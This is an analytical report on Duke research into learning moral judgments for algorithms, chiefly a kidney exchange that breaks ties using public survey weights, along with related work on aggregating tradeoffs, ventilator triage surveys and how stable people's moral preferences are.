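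Conitzer had begun work on a related problem before the grant. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, asked how a society could settle on numbers such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as one gallon of gasoline. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, applied the idea to moral decisions by machines. One person's answers might imply that a 20-year-old's life is worth 1.5 times a 50-year-old's, while another's might imply a ratio of 1.1. A program that steers cars or matches kidney patients would need a single ratio.

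When there are only two things to compare, the median, or middle answer, works well because one voter with an extreme opinion has little influence on it and nobody gains by exaggerating. With three or more, the medians can be inconsistent with each other. Let t(a,b) be the number of units of b that are as bad as one unit of a. A voter's numbers are consistent only if t(a,b) × t(b,c) = t(a,c). For example, if one unit of a is as bad as two of b, and one unit of b is as bad as two of c, then one unit of a has to be as bad as four of c. In the table, every voter's numbers meet this condition, but the medians do not.

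| | t(a,b) | t(b,c) | t(a,c) | t(a,b) × t(b,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A program that used the medians would treat one a as equal to two c when it compared them directly, but to four c when it compared each with b. In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) therefore looked for the consistent set of numbers closest to the votes. The obvious measure of closeness, the sum of the differences between the chosen numbers and each voter's numbers, gives results that depend on the units. In their example with forest, gasoline and trash, this rule makes a gallon of gasoline as bad as 1.5 bags of trash if forest is measured in square metres, but as bad as two bags if the same judgments are expressed in square centimetres.

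The rule they proposed compares logarithms instead. For each consistent set, it adds up |log t(a,b) − log tᵢ(a,b)| over every voter and every pair, where tᵢ(a,b) is the number voter i gave, and it selects the set with the smallest total. Only ratios matter, so the gap between 1 and 2 counts as much as the gap between 1,000 and 2,000, and a change of units has no effect. Conitzer and colleagues proved that, among rules that minimise a distance of this general form, only the logarithmic one meets a strict version of this independence from units and always selects the median when there are just two activities.

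The logarithmic rule produces a tie for the voters in the table. With logarithms to base 2, the sum is 4 for each voter's own set of numbers and for many sets in between, such as about 1.59, 1.59 and 2.52. No consistent set has a lower sum. The rule ensures a consistent answer here, but the designers would need another way to choose among the tied sets. Such wide ties should be less common among many voters with more varied opinions.

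The result can also depend on how someone divides the question, as Conitzer, Brill and Freeman showed in 2015. Suppose everyone agrees that gasoline does one unit of harm to the climate and one unit of harm to energy independence. The first voter thinks the climate harm is as bad as 2 bags of trash and the energy harm as bad as 1. The second voter says 1 and 2, and the third says 1 and 1. If they vote on gasoline as a whole, their totals are 3, 3 and 2, so the median is 3. If they vote on each harm separately, both medians are 1, for a total of 2. Whoever chooses the features for a moral program could influence its decisions in the same way.

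None of the three papers on societal tradeoffs acknowledges the FLI grant, so they are not grant outputs. Conitzer and Zhang and their co-authors tested their algorithms on computer-generated votes, which can show how fast an algorithm runs but not whether people would accept its answers. Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that the number of patient types multiplies as a program uses more attributes, until even their faster algorithm could not list them all. Zhang and Conitzer's separate theoretical paper, *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments* (2019), came closer to the original Duke plan. They studied how to ask several people about individual examples and turn their judgments into a policy that also covers other cases.

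### Copying present prejudice

A fair way of combining judgments does not help when most people are wrong in the same way. Conitzer raised this objection himself in the interview Kumar quoted. He said that if researchers had run the same tests a hundred years earlier, the answers would have been much more racist and sexist. A hundred years from now, people may find some of today's conduct, such as the treatment of animals, completely immoral. A program trained on current answers risks "getting stuck at whatever our current level of moral development is".

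Chaudhuri and Vardi had raised a similar worry, that a program trained on human judgments can never be morally better than humans. Conitzer and colleagues replied in their 2017 paper that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes, and that a learning algorithm may produce a rule that conflicts with some of the answers it was trained on. They added that even human-level moral decisions would be a great accomplishment for such a young field.

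These replies work for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a prejudice that most people share. Suppose 80 of every 100 people think it acceptable to pay women less for the same work. Asking a million people instead of a hundred would only measure the prejudice more precisely. An algorithm that overrules some of its training answers would probably overrule the 20 dissenters, whose answers do not fit the pattern.

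The team's plan to study what the model had learned was a more promising reply. If a model predicts people's verdicts better when it takes a person's race into account, that is evidence that race affects those verdicts. The original project summary proposed that people compare their judgments with the system's output to find out which of their judgments were distorted by bias, partiality or inattention to relevant factors. The 2017 paper adds that machine learning might uncover general moral principles that people had not been aware of, and that these could improve their intuitions.

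The answers used to train a model can show that a feature affects people's judgments, but not whether that effect is a bias. For example, a model might show that people favour younger patients for kidneys. Some would call this age discrimination, while others would defend it because younger patients have more years to gain. Removing a suspect feature also may not remove its influence. In the decision tree from the slides, deleting the question about income would leave the question about an address, which could partly stand in for poverty.

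Researchers could go further and train the program on idealised judgments, meaning what people would conclude if they were impartial and considered everything relevant. The mistakes named in the project summary suggest this approach, and it would answer Conitzer's objection more directly because the program would no longer aim to match present opinion. But researchers would need a standard of impartiality, and they could not simply derive one from the same prejudiced answers. Neither the progress report nor the 2017 paper gives a procedure for idealising judgments.

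By September 2016, the team had made little progress in testing whether learned features expose bias. It was still trying to interpret the features its recommender systems had generated, and it reported no bias found this way. Several members of the team later worked with other researchers to measure how AI "assessments" influence people's moral decisions (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). Feedback from a program can improve people's judgments only if it influences them, but a biased program could influence them just as much. A direct test would require identifying a bias in a trained model, showing it to the people whose answers produced it, and checking whether they changed their minds for good reasons.

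## Public judgments in a kidney exchange algorithm

The Duke team's most developed attempt to learn from people's answers was a study of kidney exchange. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which patients should come first, turned the answers into weights, and built the weights into a matching algorithm. Rachel Freedman started the project as an undergraduate at Duke. Her co-authors included Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong, and John Dickerson of the University of Maryland. A first version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. The paper acknowledges partial support from FLI's grant to Duke.

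### Cycles, chains and ties

To find swaps between patients whose own donors are incompatible, programmers represent the pool of participants as a graph, with a point for each patient-donor pair and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, represents a set of transplants in which every donor gives a kidney and every patient receives one. Hospitals have to perform these transplants at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once his own patient had a kidney, so exchanges typically limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Many exchanges also use chains, which start with a volunteer who gives a kidney to a patient he doesn't know. That patient's own donor then gives to another patient, and so on.

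Each donor can give only one kidney, so a pair can take part in only one cycle or chain. The standard algorithm looks for the set of non-overlapping cycles and chains that produces the most transplants. This problem is NP-hard once cycles can include three or more pairs, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Exchanges therefore rely on specialised optimisation software.

Often several sets of transplants are equally large. Freedman's undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), gives an example with six patient-donor pairs. Pairs 5 and 6 can swap donors. Donor 1 can give to patient 3 or patient 4, donors 3 and 4 can both give to patient 2, and donor 2 can give to patient 1. The exchange can complete the cycle through pairs 1, 3 and 2 or the cycle through pairs 1, 4 and 2, but not both. In each case five patients receive a kidney,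 and either patient 3 or patient 4 goes without. If the algorithm only counts transplants, the choice between those two patients depends on details of the software.

Most real exchanges also put weights on possible transplants. In the United States a committee sets these weights, using factors such as how hard the patient is to match, which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Freedman and her co-authors considered this process opaque and ad hoc. They wanted to derive weights from the moral judgments of a wider group.

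### Which attributes should count

The team first recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list, then listed four factors that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. The table lists the categories that more people wanted to include than exclude, and how many people named each one.

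| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The team kept the top three factors because mentions dropped sharply from 44 to 18. The figure for age is probably too high, since the instructions used age as their example of a possible factor. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged this, but said that age was a common answer in informal trials and already played some part in kidney policy. They also noted that people can list only what comes to mind. Perhaps 30 participants would have agreed that a criminal record should count if asked directly.

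### From choices to weights

The researchers gave each of the three attributes two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people from the same website saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices. Half of the participants saw the two patients in reverse order on the screen, which made almost no difference.

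To turn the choices into weights, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians apply to contests between players. Each profile *i* has a positive weight w_i, and the probability that a participant chooses profile *i* over profile *j* is

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the researchers can set one weight to 1. In their example, 63 of 100 people choose patient A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. The best-fitting weights are 1 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which imply 64, 71 and 59 choices. The match is not exact because two free ratios must fit three results. The table shows the weights the team estimated for its eight profiles.

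| Age | Drinking | Other health | How often chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

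The raw counts in Freedman's thesis show that more participants chose the younger patient in all 16 pairs where the patients differed in age. Even when the 30-year-old drank heavily and had had cancer and the 70-year-old had neither problem, the younger patient won, though only by 151 votes to 138. But these weights rank the 70-year-old higher, and the model implies that 66% of people would choose that patient, compared with the 48% who did.

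The discrepancy arises because a profile's weight depends on its results against all the others. The 70-year-old easily beat three opponents who were worse off in at least one respect and better off in none, while the 30-year-old faced only one such opponent. The choice of profiles can therefore affect which of two ranks higher, and a different list might have reversed these two. The problem is small here, since the ranking agrees with the majority in the other 27 pairs.

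The team also estimated the effect of each attribute separately. As printed, the estimates imply that participants minded cancer more than heavy drinking, but 201 of 289 chose a light drinker with cancer over a heavy drinker without it. The estimates appear to be printed out of order, because they fit the model only if some are moved to different rows. After this reordering, being 70 multiplies a patient's weight by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29.

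### How the weights decide

The adapted algorithm solves the matching problem twice. It first treats all patients alike and finds Q, the largest possible number of transplants. Then it looks for the set of cycles and chains with the highest total weight among those that still include at least Q patients. If x_c is 1 when the algorithm selects cycle or chain *c* and 0 when it doesn't, the second step is to

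maximise Σ_c x_c (Σ_{v in c} w_v), subject to Σ_c x_c |c| ≥ Q,

where w_v is the weight of patient *v*'s profile and |c| is the number of patients in *c*. As before, no pair can be in more than one selected cycle or chain.

In the example with six pairs, Q is 5. Suppose patient 3 is a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a weight of 0.103 and patient 4 is a 70-year-old light drinker with a weight of 0.070, both otherwise healthy. The other four patients receive kidneys in both solutions, so the solution with patient 3 has a total 0.033 higher, and patient 4 does not receive one. If patient 3 also had skin cancer in remission, his weight would be only 0.036 and the kidney would go to patient 4, against the narrow majority in the survey.

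The weights only break ties, so they can never reduce the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues set this limit because participants had only compared one patient with one other. Those answers do not show whether participants would save one young patient instead of two old ones.

The size of the weights is harder to justify than their order. Weights of 1 and 0.236 mean that people are very likely to choose the first patient over the second, but the team noted that they do not make her life more than four times as important. Size could still affect the result when two solutions differ by several patients. For example, if one solution saves the patients ranked first and last and another saves those ranked second and third, the totals are 1.003 and 0.339, so the first solution wins. The researchers also tried weights with the same order but tiny equal steps, from 1 down to 0.993. With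 these, the totals are 1.993 and 1.997, so the second solution wins.

Such cases mattered little in simulations, where the two sets of weights produced nearly the same results for every profile, as did other weights that kept the profiles in the same order. This also makes the Bradley-Terry model less important to the study, because when every participant compares every pair, the model ranks the profiles in the same order as a simple count of how often people chose them. The model would be more useful in a larger study where each person saw only some of the pairs.

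### Who gained and who lost

The team tested the algorithm on a simulated exchange, with patients modelled on the US national pool where data allowed and otherwise on the general population. Each day some pairs arrived, some left, and the algorithm matched some of those present. Each planned match had a 50% chance of going ahead, because many real matches fall through when doctors find a late incompatibility or a surgeon rejects the organ. The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each with the standard algorithm and with the adapted one.

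Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of pairs in every profile, but the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Match rates rose substantially for the three highest-ranked profiles and fell substantially for the three lowest. The paper plots the rate for each profile but doesn't list the figures. Freedman (2020) simulated the adapted algorithm again in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* and reported that it almost always matched patients with the top profile. If the top profile's rate was close to 100%, the bottom profile's must have been roughly 50%, down from 62%.

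Nearly all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can accept only a type O kidney, and a type AB kidney can go only to a type AB patient. Other pairs had a high chance of being matched under both algorithms. The public's opinion of a 70-year-old who drank heavily therefore made little difference if he was easy to match, but it could determine whether he received a kidney if he had type O blood.

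### Public opinion about age and drinking

In her thesis, Freedman gave two reasons for consulting the public. Anyone might need a kidney, so everyone has a stake in the policy. An exchange also depends on patients and donors continuing to join, and they may be more willing if the public has had a say in the rules. A committee has to make the same moral choices, with no assurance that its members' values are widely shared.

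But the participants did not represent the public well. Almost half were between 26 and 35, an age group that the resulting weights favour. They also lacked medical knowledge, and someone who does not know the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission can't judge how much the cancer should count. Freedman and colleagues agreed that whoever sets the weights should have access to expert advice, but they did not want to leave every question to doctors. They remarked that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much it matters that a patient has small children.

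It matters why participants counted heavy drinking against a patient. Some may have expected a heavy drinker to do worse after a transplant, a medical prediction that doctors could check and correct. Others may have thought that a heavy drinker was partly to blame for his illness and so deserved the kidney less. Doctors have no special authority on that question, but a hospital might still refuse to act on blame, however many people wanted it to. The researchers chose alcohol because people can control how much they drink and because it can contribute to kidney disease, so their question encouraged both kinds of reasoning. The survey asked participants to explain their strategy, but the paper does not use the answers. Age raises the same difficulty. In addition, a comparison between patients aged 30 and 70 gives little guidance on a choice between patients aged 50 and 55.

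Freedman shared Conitzer's worry about copying prejudice. "Morality is not determined by popular vote," she wrote in the thesis, where she suggested a separate supervisory system to stop an algorithm from learning prejudices such as racial bias. The published study used a simpler safeguard, leaving out attributes that most people consider irrelevant, so the algorithm could not learn to use race directly. Freedman and her coauthors accepted that subtler forms of bias could remain. The safeguard also does not address bias in how people treat attributes they do consider relevant, such as age.

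Public judgments may also change after people see an AI's output. In an experiment on kidney allocation, Chan and colleagues gave participants random assessments of their own morality, presented as an AI's. Those told they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a higher life expectancy. If an exchange published its rankings and then surveyed the public again, the new survey might partly measure the influence of those rankings.

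### Can a tie-breaker shut patients out?

Using the weights only to break ties protects the total number of transplants, but when the total stays the same, any kidney that goes to a favoured patient is one that somebody else does not get. The adapted algorithm applies the same order every day, so a patient who loses a tie and stays in the pool may lose again the next day to a newcomer with a higher rank. He would win some of these ties if the algorithm chose at random, but under a fixed order he loses every one in which a single higher-ranked patient could take his place.

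In the simulation, some patients of every profile received transplants. Even patients in the lowest group were sometimes easy to match or belonged to the only solution with the most transplants. But the average for a profile hides what happens to its hard-to-match patients, whose chances depend most on how ties are broken. Some of them could become too ill for a transplant while waiting, although breaking ties at random would have given them a reasonable chance of receiving one.

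Freedman and colleagues took no position on whether this effect counts for or against their method, but they expected it to persist with real data and with weights from a more thorough process. A defender of the method could argue that every exchange has to break ties somehow, and that an undisclosed detail of the software is hardly a better reason to refuse someone a kidney than a public ranking. An open lottery would also avoid leaving ties to the software, however, so this argument doesn't favour a public ranking over a lottery.

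Freedman's 2020 paper offers something between the two. She objected that a single set of weights always puts a light drinker ahead of a heavy drinker when they are otherwise alike, even though some participants disagreed. She used an economic model of consumer demand to estimate how the importance of youth, light drinking and good health varied across the participants. Whenever a new pair entered the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew one set of preferences at random from this distribution, with widely shared preferences more likely to be drawn, and used it to weigh the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. It still maximized the number of transplants.

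In 50 five-year simulations of each method, match rates under this algorithm fell between those under equal treatment and the fixed ranking. Low-ranked patients therefore lost less than they did under the fixed ranking. Freedman also measured where each recipient's profile ranked in the preferences drawn for the donor's pair, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median average rank was 3.24 for her algorithm, 3.66 for the fixed ranking and 4.06 for equal treatment. This is weak evidence that her method satisfies the public better, because the ranks come from the same random draws that the algorithm was designed to satisfy. Freedman thanks the Duke team for the survey data but does not acknowledge FLI, so the paper is follow-on work.

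### No known adoption

No kidney exchange appears to have adopted the method, and the researchers did not ask any to. They called the study a proof of concept and advised against using their weights on real patients. A real exchange would need more than two values for an attribute such as age and would have to involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Schaich Borg similarly told a reporter for The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney*, "We're not advocating that AI replace human decision-making." Duke still called the kidney work a pilot study several years later, in Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)*.

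The team claimed to have shown that "there are no fundamental technical obstacles" to such a system. The remaining obstacles are mostly institutional. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the US national exchange under a written policy, and its kidney committee proposes changes, as OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* explains. Anyone wanting to add public judgments about drinking would have to persuade that committee and presumably defend each attribute in public.

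### The ventilator survey

During the COVID-19 pandemic, members of the Duke team and colleagues at Oxford used a similar survey method to ask the British public how doctors should choose between patients when there are too few ventilators. They did not build an algorithm. Duke lists the resulting paper, *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022), among the outcomes of its moral AI team. However, the surveys began in June 2020, almost two years after FLI's end date for multi-year grants, so the paper is better classed as follow-on work.

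In the first survey, 525 people listed features that doctors should and should not consider. The features they most often said doctors should consider were age (81%), general health (73%) and the prospect of recovery (72%). The feature they most often said doctors should ignore was race (56%). In the second survey, 505 people rated 30 features from −3 (strongly against giving the patient a ventilator) to +3 (strongly in favour). Patients who would die very soon without a ventilator had the highest average rating (2.02), followed by pregnant patients (1.98). Patients who had committed a violent crime had the lowest (−0.65), followed by those who had caught the virus through needless risks (−0.41).

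These answers partly agree with guidance from the British Medical Association, which recommends allocating ventilators by medical benefit and treating everyone as equals. But 57% of participants wanted to favour patients with several dependents, which the guidance does not, and 46% would count a violent crime against a patient. Chan and colleagues argued that these opinions matter if publicly funded hospitals ought to respond to the community's values, and that rules too far from public morality could reduce trust in the medical profession. They did not conclude that doctors should follow the opinions, and they cautioned that participants might have answered differently if they had discussed the arguments or received information about them.

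The results also show a weakness in the first step of the kidney study. Only 3% of people in the first ventilator survey listed pregnancy, yet 86% of those in the second wanted it to count in a patient's favour. The kidney researchers dropped every attribute that few people mentioned unprompted, including dependents, so they may have left out some that participants would have considered important.

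The two projects also produced different answers about age. In the kidney survey, the majority always chose the younger patient. In the second ventilator survey, being older counted slightly in a patient's favour on average (0.47), and only 21% of participants counted it against the patient. The countries and treatments differed, and the choice between patients aged 30 and 70 was stark, but the form of the question may also matter. The British participants could answer that age should make no difference, while the Americans had to choose one patient. Chan and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their results on disability, where people who gave a neutral rating might still have chosen the patient without a disability if forced to. Forced choices do not always favour the young, however. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020), an earlier British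 survey, found that people preferred an older but less frail patient to a younger, frailer one.

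## Whether people's moral answers are stable enough to learn from

Each participant in the kidney study saw each pair of patients once and had to choose between them. The study's weights describe people's moral preferences only if participants would give much the same answers on another day, and only if a forced choice reflects a real preference. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and other researchers later tested both assumptions, again using choices between kidney patients.

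### The same patients on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order in which the patients and their features appeared, to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. In a small study, 19 of 30 recruits answered enough questions to be included, and in a larger one, 52 of 82 did. In the larger study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so a participant could see it up to 20 times. The acknowledgements list OpenAI and Duke as funders, not FLI, so the paper is follow-on work.

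For each pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the percentage of a participant's answers that favored the patient she chose more often. A participant who always makes the same choice scores 100%, and one who splits her answers evenly scores 50%. The table shows one easy pair and the three hard pairs from the larger study. "Years" means years of life the patient would gain, and "hours" means expected weekly work after the transplant.

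| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, 2 elderly dependents, 5 years waiting, 30 hours, normal weight | 5 years, no dependents, 3 years waiting, 40 hours, overweight | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 25 years, 2 elderly dependents, 5 years waiting, 10 hours, normal weight | 20 years, 1 dependent, 7 years waiting, 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| 10 years, 1 elderly dependent, 5 years waiting, 20 hours, underweight | 20 years, no dependents, 3 years waiting, 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
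| 5 years, no elderly dependents, 7 years waiting, 20 hours, normal weight | 10 years, 2 dependents, 3 years waiting, 30 hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the hard pairs, people went against their own usual answer 12–14% of the time. In the smaller study, participants did so about 10% of the time on the one pair that clearly divided them. The abstract gives a range of 10–18%, but the tables do not support the upper end. An earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8–20% of participants reversed their judgment in trolley-style dilemmas, where the choice is between sacrificing someone and doing nothing.

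The stability score overstates how steady people's answers are. Someone who guessed at random would score about 59% over 20 appearances of a pair, because one patient would usually come out ahead by chance. The averages and the spread between participants imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same hard pair would differ about one time in five. Individual scores on the hard pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants answered consistently on all six pairs.

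Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on the pair that split participants most evenly. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients does not explain much either, since the patients differ on all five features in both the easy pair in the table and the hard pairs.

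Reversals were more common when the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, added up the weights for each patient, and found that answers were less stable when the two totals were similar (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). They also used the repeated answers to estimate the weights, which may inflate the correlation. But the finding is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone building a model, because the cases that are most informative about how a person trades one feature against another are also the ones she answers least reliably.

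The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people on 73.4%. To find out how much disagreement comes from having few answers per session, they also trained models on the answers of an imaginary participant who always applied one fixed rule. Those models agreed 88.6% of the time. So more than half of the disagreement between two models of the same person could arise even if that person were perfectly consistent.

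Boerstler and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because their imaginary participant never made mistakes. A person with fixed weights who occasionally gave the wrong answer would also fall short of 88.6%. A fairer baseline would have included random errors at the rate seen in the repeated pairs.

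### When people may flip a coin

A person who wavers between two patients may have no preference for either. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues let people express this. They showed 15 pairs of patients to two groups of about 60 people each. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin". This research is also follow-on work, funded in part by the Templeton World Charity Foundation and several US government agencies.

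People who were allowed to flip a coin did so in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. For one pair of patients, 35 people flipped, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. The other group, which had to choose, split 54 to 6 on the same pair. A researcher who saw only the forced vote would conclude that nearly everyone had a clear preference, when most people who could flip a coin did so. McElfresh and colleagues report the same pattern for patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin.

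There is no simple way to convert one kind of vote into the other. Across the 15 pairs, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes when people were forced to choose. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient got 89% of the votes if the flips are ignored, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. The statistical test behind this comparison treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave 15, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. Still, it seems that many people who would flip a coin lean slightly towards one patient, and that a forced choice records the lean without showing how slight it is.

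This matters for the kidney algorithm because even a tiny difference in weight breaks a tie. Even if most people think that one extra drink a week should not decide who gets a kidney, an algorithm trained on forced choices will decide on that basis every time.

### How people explain their choices

Surveys record what people choose but not how they reach the choice. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues therefore interviewed 20 members of the US public. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They said which features should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasoning. Two of the pairs came from the hard cases in the stability study, and these divided the interviewees too, by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

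Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One didn't care whether a patient had one dependent or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, since the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some participants ranked the features and looked at the second only if the patients were close on the first, while others gave each patient points for every feature in his favour.

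The importance of a feature could also depend on the rest of the case. Two participants thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A third gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in another because the patients in the first pair were more alike in other respects.

Some participants held past drinking or smoking against a patient because they doubted he would look after a new kidney, and others because they blamed him for the habit. If he had since stopped drinking, that might reassure the people worried about the kidney, but not those who blamed him.

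Four of the 20 changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One said a patient's working hours should not matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in some judgments, and several of them wanted more information about the patients.

When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving each feature a weight came closest to what they did, but they could give only relative weights, not numbers. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledged that people's accounts of their reasoning may differ from how they actually decide. Each participant made only three choices, which is too few to check their account against.

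In the stability study, a standard machine-learning method matched roughly 90% of each participant's choices on average, so someone who only wants to predict choices might argue that a model does not need to reason like a person. But a model that matches most choices can still fail where a threshold or an exception applies. One interviewee also worried that an AI would not have her "thought process" and so might set priorities she did not share.

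### What each failure does to a learned model

Random slips do the least damage. Suppose a person has a settled preference for patient A but answers B by mistake 14% of the time. If researchers ask her three times and take the majority answer, they get her real preference about 95% of the time. Slips also tend not to change which patient the majority of a group chooses. If 70 in every 100 people prefer A and everyone slips at this rate, about 64 will answer A. The Bradley-Terry model would underestimate the strength of the preference, putting the ratio of the weights at 1.8 instead of 2.3, but in the kidney simulations only the order of the weights made much difference.

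Narrow majorities, such as the 151 to 138 vote in the original kidney survey, are less reliable. If a fifth of those participants had answered differently on another day, as happened with the hard pairs in the stability study, about 58 people would have switched. A net shift of seven would have reversed the result.

Averaging repeated answers does not correct for a change of mind. If a participant favours A for six sessions and then decides, for good reasons, that B should have the kidney, most of her ten answers still favour A. Asking her more often before the change gives the outdated view more weight.

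Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. In active learning, an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, to learn their preferences from fewer questions. The researchers simulated people who gave each feature a weight, some of whom changed their weights partway through, and compared two active learning algorithms with a method that chose questions at random. OpenAI and Duke funded this work and the interviews, and FLI does not appear in either paper's acknowledgments.

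When there were five features and the person's preferences changed after ten questions, the better algorithm usually recovered quickly and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both algorithms generally did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to learn about preferences the person no longer held.

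The simulations also show that a person who wavers on close cases is much easier to learn from than one whose priorities shift from moment to moment, although both may reverse their answers equally often in a survey. In one version, the simulated person had fixed weights but made errors in comparing the two patients, mostly when they were closely matched. The better algorithm still learned faster than random questioning, even with a lot of noise. In the other version, the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, and active learning lost almost all of its advantage.

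More answers do not fix a model that has the wrong form. For example, a person may care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. A model that gives every dependent the same weight will underrate the first, overrate the second, or both. When Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose weight for one feature depended on another, accuracy fell as the number of such links grew. It also fell when people relied on information the algorithm did not have.

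The original kidney study avoided part of this problem by giving each of its eight patient profiles a separate weight, so it did not assume that the effects of age, drinking and health add up. That works only with very few features. The larger stability study had 5,760,000 possible pairs of patients. No survey could ask about more than a small fraction of them, so a model must assume some general form to predict answers about the rest.

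### Attempts at repair

The simplest remedy is to repeat difficult questions at different times, which Boerstler and colleagues recommended whenever the stakes are high. Repetition shows which answers are unstable but doesn't by itself explain why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) presents the same six kidney cases twice in every session, so researchers can compare two answers from the same day with answers from different days. A person who answers consistently within each session but differently between early and late ones has probably changed her mind. Contradictory answers within a session more likely reflect noise or indecision.

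Researchers could also collect judgments after people have had time to reflect. Keswani and colleagues suggested, but did not test, adding short interviews to surveys or using citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to reach agreement. Their interviews show that people can revise their views when they have to explain them, but nobody checked later whether the revised views lasted. A fair test would assign some participants to discuss their reasons and others to answer as usual, then compare how often people in each group reversed their choices over the following weeks. Thinking longer may not be enough, since participants in the stability study already spent more time on the answers they tended to contradict.

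McElfresh and colleagues tried to model indecision directly. In their second study, 132 people could flip a coin and another 132 could not, and each person judged 40 random pairs of patients. The researchers expressed five possible reasons for indecision as formulas. A person might be undecided because the two patients are nearly equal, they are very different, both have a weak claim, both have a strong claim, or neither is better in every respect.

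In the model for nearly equal patients, each possible answer gets a score. If u(A) and u(B) are the values a person places on the two patients, the score is u(A) − u(B) for choosing A, u(B) − u(A) for choosing B, and a fixed number λ for flipping a coin. The probability of an answer with score S is

P = e^S / (sum of e^score over all three answers).

With λ = 1 and a gap of 0.5 in favour of A, the person flips a coin 55% of the time, chooses A 33% of the time and B 12%. If the gap grows to 3, she chooses A 88% of the time and flips a coin 12%.

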